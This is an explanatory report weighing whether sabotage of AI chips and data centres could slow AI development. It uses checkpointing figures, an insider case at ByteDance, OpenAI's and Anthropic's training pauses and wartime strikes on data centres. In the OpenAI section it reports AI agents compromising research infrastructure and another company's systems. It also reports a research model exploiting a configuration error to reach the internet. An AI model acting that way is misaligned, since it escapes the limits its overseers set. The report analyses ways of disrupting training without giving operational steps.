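# Sabotage of AI training infrastructure as a way to slow AI development: whether it could work and who would pay

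## What sabotage of AI infrastructure means, and why anyone thinks it could slow AI

Sabotage of artificial intelligence (AI) infrastructure is deliberate damage to, or disruption of, the equipment, software or supplies used to develop more capable AI models, in order to stop or slow that development. The equipment is mostly specialised computer chips and the data centres that house them. A few strategists who write about rivalry between states have proposed such sabotage, as have some militant groups that oppose modern technology altogether. Most organisations that campaign for a pause in AI reject it.

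Sabotage seems a plausible way to slow AI because the most capable models are trained on very large computing clusters, which could perhaps be broken. These clusters cost billions and draw as much power as a city. Ordinary software is harder to stop, since anyone with a copy and a laptop can keep working on it. But there are several more steps between a broken cluster and slower AI, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

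### What a frontier model needs

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Above all, they need computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from AI chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call compute a core determinant of what AI can do, and want governments to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium. (Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Wang a founder of the data company Scale AI.) The comparison rests on scarcity, since few companies can make chips good enough for frontier models, and most of the world's AI compute is in large data centres.

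A data centre gives the chips electricity, cooling and fast connections to one another. Electricity is often the hardest of these to secure. Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026) reports that Denmark has curbed new grid connections after data-centre applications passed 60 gigawatts, more than eight times the country's peak consumption. AI development also depends on a fairly small body of researchers and engineers who know how to keep thousands of chips working together and which methods are worth trying. Better methods reach the same capability with less compute. The field calls this algorithmic progress, and damage to a building does not undo it.

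A model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, chips repeatedly process text and other data, measure the error in the model's outputs, and adjust the weights to reduce it. Barnett and Scher (2025) say in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that frontier training uses many thousands of advanced chips. The chips work in sync, so a fault in one can delay the rest.

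Developers prepare for such faults by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which an interrupted run can restart. Suppose a run saves a checkpoint every three hours and everything stops on day sixty. If the latest checkpoint is intact, the developer loses at most three hours of training, plus however long the machines stand idle. Anyone who assumes that one interruption ruins a whole run will therefore overestimate the damage.

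Inference means running a finished model to serve users, and it competes with training for chips. An attack on a site that only does inference would cut off customers but might not delay the next model, at least at first. A developer that loses training chips can often take some from inference, which slows service to users. Training itself now includes a good deal of inference, because in reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that worked.

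People who want to slow AI mostly care about training. PauseAI, a campaign group, asks for a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems", as quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want states to spare data centres that only run consumer services. But those data centres look much the same from outside as the ones used for training.

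### What counts as sabotage

Under this definition, sabotage is deliberate, directed at things, and intended to stop or slow something. An accidental cooling failure that ruins a week of training doesn't count. Nor does stripping a data centre of copper to sell as scrap, because although the theft causes disruption, the thief isn't trying to slow AI.

Lawful protest works by persuasion. In November 2026 a coalition of more than 100 groups, Stop Dirty Data Centres, held actions across Europe to demand a moratorium on new construction until governments have settled how to decide which projects are needed. It does not ask anyone to close existing sites, according to Tom's Hardware. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that in one of the actions hundreds of people forced their way onto the construction site of a Microsoft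 data centre in Amsterdam and some climbed onto the roof. Police arrested up to 200 of them, and the activists face accusations of theft and property damage. Forcing a way onto a site goes beyond lawful protest, but standing on a roof with a smoke canister is an illegal demonstration rather than sabotage. If the allegation of damage holds up and the purpose was to delay the building work, that part of the action was sabotage.

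Blockades are harder to classify. The group Stop AI blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likens its approach to that of radical environmentalists. Its members planned to argue in court that they had acted to prevent imminent harm, and hoped that a win would free them to block data centres too, according to *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Blocking an office entrance is civil disobedience because it keeps staff out without touching the equipment. A blockade that disrupted a data centre's supply of spare parts would come much closer to sabotage.

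A strike withdraws labour. It can stop a training run as surely as a power cut, but the strikers damage nothing, and the developer can end the stoppage by coming to terms with them. (Some industrial unionists of the early twentieth century did use "sabotage" for deliberately slow work. That sense has mostly died out.)

Planning objections use the state's own procedures. Dave Karpf, who teaches and writes about digital politics, calls local opposition to data centres a "bankshot". Zoning fights slow construction, which makes it harder for the industry to sustain the impression of inevitable progress, and without that impression, he thinks, the investment bubble bursts. His aim is to weaken the industry's political power and has little to do with preventing extinction. Still, a refused permit and a burnt-out building can both leave a developer without the same data centre. If a shortage of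 compute slows AI, it should do so in either case, so evidence about one bears on the other. The two differ mainly in who decides, who gets hurt and how everyone else responds.

The distinction between protest and sabotage matters to peaceful protesters, who can also draw police attention. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, cite a document they obtained showing that Philadelphia police scan social media for posts against AI data centres. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, found that most of the people US police had arrested at data-centre protests by early August had acted peacefully and broken minor rules. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, a study of anti-technology violence for a counter-terrorism institute, warns that grouping lawful critics with violent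 extremists would confirm the extremists' story about surveillance and control, and so help them recruit.

Some definitions of sabotage, such as that of Hendrycks and colleagues, also include stealing a model's weights and poisoning its training data. Both are better treated separately when the question is delay. Theft gives the thief a copy of the model and leaves the victim with the original, so if it changes the pace of AI at all, it probably speeds it up. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model is worse or untrustworthy. The chips still run on schedule, and the harm appears later, when people use the model. It makes sense for strategists to group all of this together, since a state that fears a rival's AI as a weapon may be content for the rival to end up with a bad model, even one that arrives on time.

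Violence against people is also distinct from sabotage of infrastructure. Lubrano finds that anti-technology militants attack researchers and executives to set an example for others, and attack infrastructure because the technological system needs it to function. In April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, an attack that put no compute at risk.

People disagree about whether property damage counts as violence. Stop AI's nonviolence policy forbids it. *You can't trust violence*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong after the Altman attack, gives three reasons for counting it as violence. First, much of the public already uses the word this way, and arguing over definitions won't help a movement that the public sees as violent. Second, attacks on property can escalate, because owners are often legally allowed to use force to defend it. Third,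 fires hurt people whatever the arsonist intended. The third reason seems the strongest, because it would hold under any definition of violence.

### Insiders, private outsiders and states

Three kinds of actor could commit sabotage, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

An insider is someone with authorised access to a developer's systems or sites, such as an employee or contractor. Insiders know what the company depends on and can get near it. But the company will look for the cause of its trouble and withdraw their access when it finds them, so it is hard for an insider to keep up the damage. Rival developers also lose nothing, because an insider works inside a single company.

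Private outsiders, whether activists or criminals, have no such access. Those in Lubrano's account are mostly lone actors and small decentralised cells, with some coordination but no common campaign. They have often attacked infrastructure that thousands of households share, because that is what they could reach. Such attacks can do expensive damage without reducing the number of AI chips.

States have intelligence services, armed forces and time. They can strike more than once, and they can also make threats, which private actors can hardly do effectively. Barnett and Scher, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI, say that a system of such threats needs security at the leading AI projects to be strong enough to keep non-state actors from getting the technology, but weak enough that rival states can see each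 other's progress and interfere with it. They also ask whether sabotage remains possible after the first few rounds, since each side repairs the weaknesses that the other has used.

The categories overlap, because a state can recruit an insider or pay a criminal group. The victim may not know for months who was behind the damage, or may guess wrong, and a government's response will depend partly on whom it blames.

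Sabotage does not include lawful enforcement by a state, such as a government closing a data centre under its own laws. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay in favour of a treaty that would allow AI chips to operate only in a limited number of supervised data centres, admits that such a treaty involves force, but argues that force under a law is predictable and therefore avoidable. A developer can read the rule and comply. A strike on a country that never signed the treaty is harder to classify, because supporters of the strike would call it enforcement and that country would surely call it an attack.

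### The chain of claims

To get from an act of sabotage to a good outcome, five things have to be true.

1. The attack removes compute from AI development.
2. The loss of compute delays new capabilities.
3. Firms cannot, or will not, make up the loss.
4. Governments and the public do not react in ways that speed development up.
5. The delay is worth what it costs.

Any one of the five claims could be false even if the others are true. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is then about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). So the plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even if every step is likely.

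Few people have defended the whole chain. Hendrycks and colleagues come closest, in the case of sabotage by states. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats this kind of deterrence as a promising alternative to a race. Militant anti-technology groups act on a cruder version, and Lubrano reads their attacks on infrastructure as meant to hasten the end of technological civilisation as a whole. By contrast, PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns all violence and commits the group to lawful means, and Stop AI said in a post quoted in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism".

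These versions depend on different links. A successful threat removes no compute. Barnett and Scher note that fear of sabotage alone might keep progress slow. Militants who want industrial society to end have little reason to ask whether delaying AI does more good than harm. The full chain matters most to someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous, wants more time to make it safe, and otherwise wants the world to go on as it is.

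An attack on AI infrastructure often delays or interrupts the use of compute without destroying any chips. A fire on a building site where no chips have been installed postpones compute that the developer was counting on for later. An interrupted training run restarts from its checkpoint. A power cut takes chips out of use until the power returns.

Destroying chips delays AI capabilities only if compute was limiting them. Barnett and Scher observe that large training runs may be relatively easy to disrupt, but that if a dangerous capability needs only a little further training of an existing model, outsiders would have little warning and little chance to prevent it. The delay also depends on whose compute is destroyed. If the leading developer loses three months and a rival is one month behind, the frontier as a whole loses about one month.

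Whether firms can make up the loss depends on money and on the supply of spare chips to buy or rent. Money is plentiful. *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* cites a McKinsey forecast that the world will spend €6.25 trillion on data centres by 2030. Chips and grid connections are scarcer, but a developer short of compute can still move chips from inference to training or drop its less promising experiments.

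If an attack removes no compute, or the firm replaces it the next week, the attack does great harm to other people without slowing AI. The reaction could even make development faster than it would have been without the attack, if a government takes AI under military protection and pays for more of it. *You can't trust violence* predicts a similar backlash, in which attacks discredit the campaign for AI safety, give governments a reason to crack down on dissent, and turn AI into a security matter, making public oversight and international cooperation much harder. This forecast comes from an opponent of violence and has little direct evidence behind it, but it identifies a danger that a count of destroyed chips would not show.

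The delay also has to be put to use. If safety researchers learn nothing and governments agree on nothing during a three-month delay, it does only harm. Barnett and Scher make the related point that even if mutual threats of sabotage freed countries from the fear of a rival's dominance, they might still rush ahead for economic reasons and build systems that nobody can control. Barnett and Scher would prefer an agreed halt with a plan for using the time. Sabotage comes with no such plan, and some of the harm falls on people who had no say in it, such as households on the same power line.

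## What happens when a training run is interrupted, by accident or by an insider

The mildest attack on AI development would stop a training run without damaging any chips. It is also the easiest to assess, because large runs already stop by accident several times a day and developers publish detailed figures on these interruptions. When a chip fails, a cable comes loose or a program crashes, the whole run usually halts until software swaps in a spare machine and restarts from the latest checkpoint.

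### The cost of one stop

Failures can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so the developer loses an average of half the checkpoint interval (T) plus the restart time (R) per stop, or T/2 + R. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) derives this formula and shows that the average of half an interval holds whatever statistical pattern the failures follow.

Saving more often makes each stop cheaper, but saving takes time too. If one checkpoint takes C minutes and failures arrive every M minutes on average, the run spends a share C/T of its time on saving and a share T/(2M) on redoing lost work. A longer interval means less saving and more redoing. The total is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives

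T = √(2 × C × M)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly rule, after Young, who published it in 1974, and Daly, who later refined it to account for recovery time. The simple version leaves out restart time because a restart takes equally long however often the run saves. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues at the chip maker Nvidia rederived the rule. They found that maximising the time a system is available gives almost the same interval, provided that saving is much quicker than restarting and restarts are short compared with the time between failures.

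Meta's training of its Llama 3 model is the best-documented example, though it is now dated and its cluster of about 16,000 chips was small by current standards. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days. It had planned 47 of them, for maintenance and the like, and the other 419 were unexpected. About 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The run was interrupted unexpectedly about once every 3.1 hours.

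If saving a checkpoint takes one minute, the best interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. An average stop then loses a little under ten minutes of work, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take up about 10 per cent of the run. Meta kept the run productive for more than 90 per cent of the time, even with restarts, so its checkpoints probably held up training for less than a minute each. Its engineers had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the rest.

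If somebody stopped such a run once a day, on top of the accidents, each stop would lose ten minutes of work and perhaps another ten minutes to restarting. Those 20 minutes are 1.4 per cent of a day, and over a 90-day run they add up to 30 hours. The developer would investigate, but its model would arrive only a day or so late.

### Larger clusters

Bigger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 chips and 2.7 hours for the Llama 3 job. The Llama 3 figure is a little below 3.1 hours, probably because it includes planned stops. If developers hadn't improved their systems, training would have become steadily more fragile as clusters grew.

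AI companies have become better at keeping training runs productive despite failures. When Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on only 992 chips, failures took up 56 per cent of the total time, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). Llama 3 lost a far smaller share of its time on sixteen times as many chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a three-month job at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was productive for up to 97 per cent of the time on 9,600 chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 95 to 97 per cent for a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips.

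The usual approach becomes inefficient at 100,000 chips, where Salpekar and colleagues put the rate at one failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster takes up to ten minutes, which can leave only eight of every 18 minutes, or 44 per cent, for useful work. Changing the checkpoint interval makes little difference, because most of the lost time goes to restarting. In *SPARe*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) also expect restarts to take up most of the training time above this size.

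To limit these stalls, Meta divided the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. If a chip fails, its group drops out and catches up later while the other groups keep training. In a test with 98,000 chips, this cut the stall from ten minutes to three and raised productive time to 80 per cent. It is less certain that the resulting model is just as good, because Meta checked that on 256 chips and extrapolated. Lee and colleagues propose a different scheme for clusters of up to 600,000 chips. They have only simulated it so far, but estimate that it would cut training time by 40 to 50 per cent compared with traditional replication.

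The 44 per cent is weak evidence that training has become fragile enough for a few deliberate stops to matter. A developer that loses half of a cluster worth billions to ordinary breakdowns has a strong reason to fix the problem, whether or not it has thought about sabotage, and the fix works whatever caused the stop. Accidents have therefore already led developers to build a good deal of protection against saboteurs. But that protection is limited. All these figures assume that parts fail a few at a time, with spares and electricity available, so they are no guide to the loss of a whole site.

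### Faults that nobody notices

A fault that spoils a run's results without stopping it can do much more damage than one that stops it, because a stopped run is easy to notice. Engineers are familiar with the accidental version, called silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta traced six of the Llama 3 interruptions to silent corruption, and that Google estimated it occurred every week or two while training its Gemini models. ByteDance counted 38,236 explicit failures and 5,948 implicit ones in three months, so roughly one failure in seven came without a clear error.

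When a developer finds such a fault, it has to go back to a checkpoint from before the fault began. It loses the time the fault went unnoticed, plus the usual half checkpoint interval and the restart time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) works this out formally and finds that slow detection increases the time lost to each error but, to a first approximation, doesn't change the best checkpoint interval. A fault that runs for two weeks and ruins everything computed in that time wastes about a thousand times as much computing time as a clean 20-minute stop.

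So hidden degradation is the more serious threat per incident. But the damage depends on nobody noticing, and the more a fault harms the model, the more likely somebody is to notice. A fault that badly damages a model shows up in testing, and one too slight for any test to detect leaves the developer with a model about as good as the one it wanted. There may be room between the two for a fault that sets a developer back weeks, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

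The accidental cases give some idea of how long detection takes. In the Meta job on 32,000 chips, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors of this kind. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and each investigation took between several hours and several days, compared with minutes for an ordinary breakdown. In one case they traced the error to 32 numbers in a model of two trillion. Deliberate damage could take longer to find, because a person might hide it.

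An insider who wanted to do lasting harm would face several obstacles. Colleagues review code changes, logs record who changed what, and developers evaluate a model repeatedly during training and again when it is finished. Developers can also run the same computation twice and compare the results, as Meta does to find machines that corrupt data. ByteDance's engineers treat human error as inevitable, so their system can undo recent code changes when a run goes wrong, whether the changes were careless or malicious. An insider who is caught may well end up in court.

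### The ByteDance intern

One public case involves an actual insider. In August 2024 ByteDance dismissed a doctoral intern for what it called malicious interference with the training of a model. TechNode (2024) reports the company's account, which is that he tampered with a project in June and July because he was unhappy with how it had allocated resources. If so, he had a grievance about his own work and no wish to slow AI in general. (People inside a company who do object to its work have other options, such as whistleblowing.)

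Rumours about the case spread on Chinese social media that October, and Fortune (2024) repeated a claim of up to $10 million in damage. ByteDance confirmed the interference and the dismissal but disputed the scale. It said the intern had disrupted a research project in the team that develops its commercial technology, but had not affected official projects or other business.

In November ByteDance sued him in the Haidian district court in Beijing for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), plus 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), a Reuters report in The Star, calls both the suit and the sum unusual for an intern. The court accepted the case, as Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. The press does not seem to have reported a judgment, so these are still ByteDance's allegations rather than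 court findings.

The rumoured figure of $10 million in damage looks too high. ByteDance had a motive to play down the damage in public, so that customers wouldn't think an intern could wreck its AI. In court it had a motive to claim more, yet it asked for only about a ninth of the rumoured figure. However, a company may sue for less than it lost if it can't prove the rest or knows that the defendant can't pay.

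ByteDance's later training shows no sign of lasting harm. By September 2025 it had used its new fault-tolerance system for more than a year, including for the three-month job with up to 97 per cent productive time. In December 2024 an image-generation paper from ByteDance's commercial technology department and Peking University, with the intern as first author, won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Yicai Global. The award is weak evidence of recovery, because the research may well predate the dispute. The intern allegedly interfered for up to two months, and the company says it lost one research project's time. One case can't establish what a more determined insider could do, and companies presumably don't publicise every incident.

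### OpenAI's pauses as a natural experiment

Interruptions caused by accidents or interns have delayed developers by minutes or, at worst, by weeks on one project. The closest thing to an experiment with a longer stop at a leading company began on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI shut down a service that it used for training. It did so after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The same agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

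The shutdown grew into a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the security work of those weeks but gives no figure. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold began on the day of the shutdown, it lasted 39 days.

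OpenAI announced its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted (Forlini, 2026, *Fortune*). It had already been testing Astra in early August, and the large run it held back was for future versions, so the launch date doesn't show how much the pause delayed its work. Sam Altman said at the time that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect releases further out (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). A frontier developer has several models at different stages, so a stop in training may not affect customers for months.

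OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company also postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, which would have been the next flagship, to have more time to meet its own safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

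OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 75 days after its predecessor and less than seven weeks after training resumed. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the new model's score on Artificial Analysis's broad index of AI capability as 62, compared with about 57 for GPT-6 Astra. In the meantime, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had overtaken GPT-6 Astra with a score of 60, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65. The best model available to customers was therefore better in November than in September, despite OpenAI's pause.

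A forced stop of the same length would be more disruptive than OpenAI's pauses in one respect, because OpenAI chose what to stop. It moved safety work to the secured systems first, kept smaller experiments going and still had all its chips. An attacker would not limit the disruption this way, and a company repairing damage might have no say in which work came back first.

In another respect they overstate it. OpenAI's machines worked, but it did not use them for the largest run until it had met new security requirements, whereas a company that suffers an outage wants to restart as soon as it can. OpenAI's new monitoring also continues after the pause, and the company estimates that it uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitors. A company might choose to add similar controls after sabotage, but its training would already be running again.

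The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows when these models would have come out without the pauses, because OpenAI has published no schedule from before them. Liu also quotes sceptics who asked how outsiders could check that the safety work justified the pause, and whether other companies might blame safety for runs that had gone badly.

Anthropic has since announced a longer delay. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so to improve security and alignment (making the model behave as intended). Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller-scale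 research continues and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical, noting that only Anthropic knows the original date and that its products kept arriving on schedule. It does accept that some date slipped, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. If the six-week delay is real, it is much longer than any that interruptions alone are likely to cause. If each stop lost 20 minutes, a saboteur would have to halt a training run about three thousand times to cause the same delay.

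## What attacks on data centres have done so far

Ordinary breakdowns disable a few machines at a time, whereas an attack can disable a whole building. Until 2026 there was little evidence of how long a data centre takes to recover from an attack, but now there is a good deal, nearly all of it from wars. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), an article by CEOBS, a charity that studies the environmental effects of conflict, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October.

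The states behind these attacks were fighting wars and had no declared aim of slowing AI, so the attacks were not strictly sabotage of AI. But a fire can put a server room out of service whatever the attacker's aim, so the time repairs take is relevant to whether sabotage would work.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, rents servers and storage to companies, universities and governments. It groups its data centres into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others in the same zone normally take over its work.

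In early March 2026, Iran retaliated for a joint US-Israeli campaign by attacking Gulf states that host American military bases. Drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The buildings suffered structural damage and lost power, and water used to fight the fires further damaged some of them. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

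The first reports were fairly mild. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* described the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier AWS software faults that had caused outages around the world, and relayed Amazon's statement that recovery in the UAE was making progress. But Amazon had already advised customers to move their work to other regions and warned them that recovery would be "prolonged", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

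The warning turned out to be right. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. At the end of that month Amazon said restoring both regions would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that AWS still listed 37 services in the UAE as disrupted. One estimate at the time was that full recovery could take nearly half a year from the first strikes.

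Half a year was too optimistic an estimate. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* reports that the damage in Bahrain affected several zones and was more than the region's backup arrangements could withstand. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that, as of 26 October, Amazon had not restored Bahrain or parts of the UAE and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. If the Bahrain region stays down until then, it will have been completely offline for about nine months.

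Most customers were back in service long before the buildings were. Amazon said in September that most had re-established operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Only customers who had kept their data in one place lost it permanently.

Amazon waived all usage charges for March, at an estimated cost of $150 million, and later suspended billing in the affected regions, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026). If it gave up the same amount every month through October, the total would be $1.2 billion. That is probably too high, because many customers moved to other Amazon regions and presumably pay there. Even $1.2 billion would be less than 3 per cent of the $42.2 billion AWS took in during the second quarter of 2026. The estimate leaves out repair costs, which Amazon does not seem to have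 published.

### What the Gulf outage implies for AI training

The strikes hit general cloud sites, and no frontier developer appears to have reported that they delayed a model. They are therefore better evidence about damage to buildings than about delays to training. A badly damaged data centre can stay out of service for well over half a year, even when one of the world's richest companies owns it. This is far longer than the interruptions of ten or twenty minutes that developers have learned to handle.

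The Gulf outage may still overstate how long a frontier developer would need to recover. AWS was repairing buildings in a region where fighting continued, and it lost a second site in Bahrain while still dealing with the first. It also had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had moved out. A developer that had lost its main training cluster would urgently want it back, and might pay a great deal to speed up repairs. Many of the largest clusters are in the United States, where a campaign of drone strikes is unlikely without a major war.

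But AI training is harder to move than most of what AWS lost. A bank can run its website on a small part of another data centre, while a frontier training run needs a whole cluster, and few companies leave one idle. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is, including for AI inference. A developer that lost a site could therefore still have all its work but nowhere to continue it.

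Permanent data loss is probably the least relevant effect of these attacks for AI training. An attack could destroy checkpoints, but a company that has spent heavily on a training run has good reason to keep a copy at another site. Finding other chips would almost certainly take longer than redoing the work since that copy was made.

AI companies have mostly kept building in the Gulf, though Iran has since made threats that mention AI. In October the speaker of its parliament warned governments and investors in the region against giving money, land or energy to AI and data companies that he accused of aiding attacks on Iran. The threat was over this alleged aid, and he did not object to AI development itself.

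### Strikes in Ukraine and Russia

The war between Russia and Ukraine has produced the case closest to AI training. From 23 September 2026, Russian strikes damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. One of them, the web host MiroHost, lost its data centre in Kyiv. Only about one customer in twenty noticed any effect, because MiroHost had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів*. A web host can afford spare servers abroad, but a frontier developer would have to keep a second cluster worth billions on standby to get the same protection.

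Ukrainian drones hit three data centres of Yandex, Russia's leading technology company, between 8 and 11 October. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* counts about five sites hit over the whole month, belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK. The sites hit in October held roughly 11 per cent of Russia's data-centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The owners had restored most services by 11 November, but the newspaper *Kommersant* reported that full repairs could take up to six months.

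Like AWS, Yandex Cloud permanently lost some data. Engineers restored access to 97.16 per cent of customer data, and the company blamed the loss of the rest on damaged equipment and missing backups, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had switched on Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since made backups the default for new virtual machines.

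The three Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, at least two of which had trained YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. People disagree about whether the supercomputers burned. If they did, this would be the first known attack to destroy a company's main equipment for training AI.

A few days after the strikes, computing specialists told the Russian science outlet T-invariant that all three machines were probably seriously damaged. They expected cleaning to take months and replacing damaged Nvidia chips to take years, according to the article, which Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Tom's Hardware also thought the machines it discussed were unlikely to have survived, given the size of the fire.

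Yandex contradicted this on 26 October. It said that all three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had moved them to more secure locations, and that it would use them again to train language models once they were back online. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) notes that this was the company's first comment on the machines since the strikes began. Stokel-Walker's later article still says that the strikes damaged AI infrastructure.

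Yandex knows far more about the damage than outside specialists estimating it from news of a fire. It also has reasons to play the damage down, since it has customers to keep and its country is at war with the attacker. A little indirect evidence supports its account. CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026) reports that Yandex withdrew its financial forecasts for 2026 but said it would need no extra capital spending and kept its long-term plans. A company that had to replace three supercomputers would presumably need to spend more. However, this evidence also comes from Yandex, and sanctions would make it hard for the company to buy the best replacements at any price.

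Even if Yandex is right, its machines were out of use for at least two weeks, since the last strike on its sites came on 11 October and the machines were still offline on 26 October. Yandex may have spent some of that time moving them out of buildings it no longer considered safe. The company has not said whether it was training a model at the time or how late it expects any model to be.

Either way, the strikes would have had little effect on the frontier of AI. The most powerful of the three machines ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and has since fallen to about 101st, because Western sanctions prevent Yandex from upgrading it. Russia was well behind the United States and China before the strikes. If the specialists were right that Yandex lost years, that would be a disaster for Russian AI but would not delay the world's next leading model. The estimate of years also depends on the sanctions.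 A company that can buy chips freely would wait less time, though perhaps still a long time when chips are scarce.

### Private attacks

Private attackers have done much less damage. In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at a data centre in Meudon, near Paris. The operator, Equinix, was building the campus for the heavy power and cooling needs of AI training, which makes this the private attack most clearly directed at AI. In a statement, the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, saying it worked with companies that develop AI for weapons and border control. Lubrano gives no figure for the damage and mentions no delay to the project.

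In July 2026, vandals damaged a data-centre site in Amsterdam, but its builder reported no delay. Four months later, protesters climbed onto a Microsoft building site in the same city.

Damage to a data centre under construction does not necessarily delay its opening, because the project may already be waiting for something else. Suppose a fire sets the builders back three weeks, but the grid connection will not be ready for another six months. If they can repair the damage in that time, the data centre opens on the same day as it would have without the fire. The owner or its insurer pays for the repairs, and the fire does not slow AI development.

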